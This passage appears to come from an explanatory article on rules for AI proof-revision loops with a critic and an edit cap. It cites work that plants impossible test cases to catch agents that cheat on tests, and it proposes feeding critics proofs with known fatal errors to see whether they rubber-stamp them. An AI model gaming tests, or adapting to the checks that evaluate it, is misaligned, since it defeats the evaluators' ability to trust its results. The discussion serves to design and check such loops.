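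A loop for written proofs has no set of tasks to rerun. The nearest substitute is a fresh critic like ProofCouncil's, because the reviser hasn't seen its objections and can't have adapted to them. But if the loop passes those objections back to the reviser, the next approval must come from another fresh critic.

Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. A proof loop could adapt this by occasionally giving the critic a proof with a known fatal error. If the critic accepts it, the designer has reason to doubt its other approvals. None of these studies tested this adaptation.

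### Rules for a capped loop

None of these studies tested a complete set of rules for revising written proofs under an edit limit. Studies of code or formal proofs directly support some of the rules below, and others are inferences.

Linked changes should count as one edit. The critic would list the later steps that depend on a correction, and the reviser would change them together. In the divisibility draft, the changes to steps 3 to 5 would count as one edit, and the loop would keep or undo all three together. This rule is an inference, although Tao and colleagues' experiment shows how much harm one missing change can do. If the linked changes cover most of the proof, the cap no longer limits much, and the loop should treat the revision as a new attempt.

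The reviser should be free to change nothing. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a system for revising research papers, which can drop an invalid objection, fix a valid one, or leave it to the author if the repair needs something like a new experiment. The evidence for the rule is fairly good but indirect. Tao and colleagues' loop spoiled working programs by continuing to edit them, and Liu and Meng eliminated regressions in one model by having it verify its answer before changing it.

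After each round, a critic should recheck the whole draft, not only the edited lines. This is an inference from Kikuta's and Kruthof's tests, in which models missed dependent changes. Programs should do any checks that need no judgment, such as confirming that the theorem hasn't changed. Woodcock and colleagues tested this directly, and their program caught all six violations.

The loop should restart when the same fault returns, so it needs a record of each fault across rounds, as PaperJury has. Li and Li's results support fresh attempts over continued repair, and Jiang and colleagues found that repeated drafts predicted failure. But nobody has tested restarting when a fault returns, or how many returns to allow first. The model probably shouldn't see the old draft when it starts again. A short note on what went wrong may be safe, since Li and Li found no clear harm from showing models their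 past error messages without the failed proofs.
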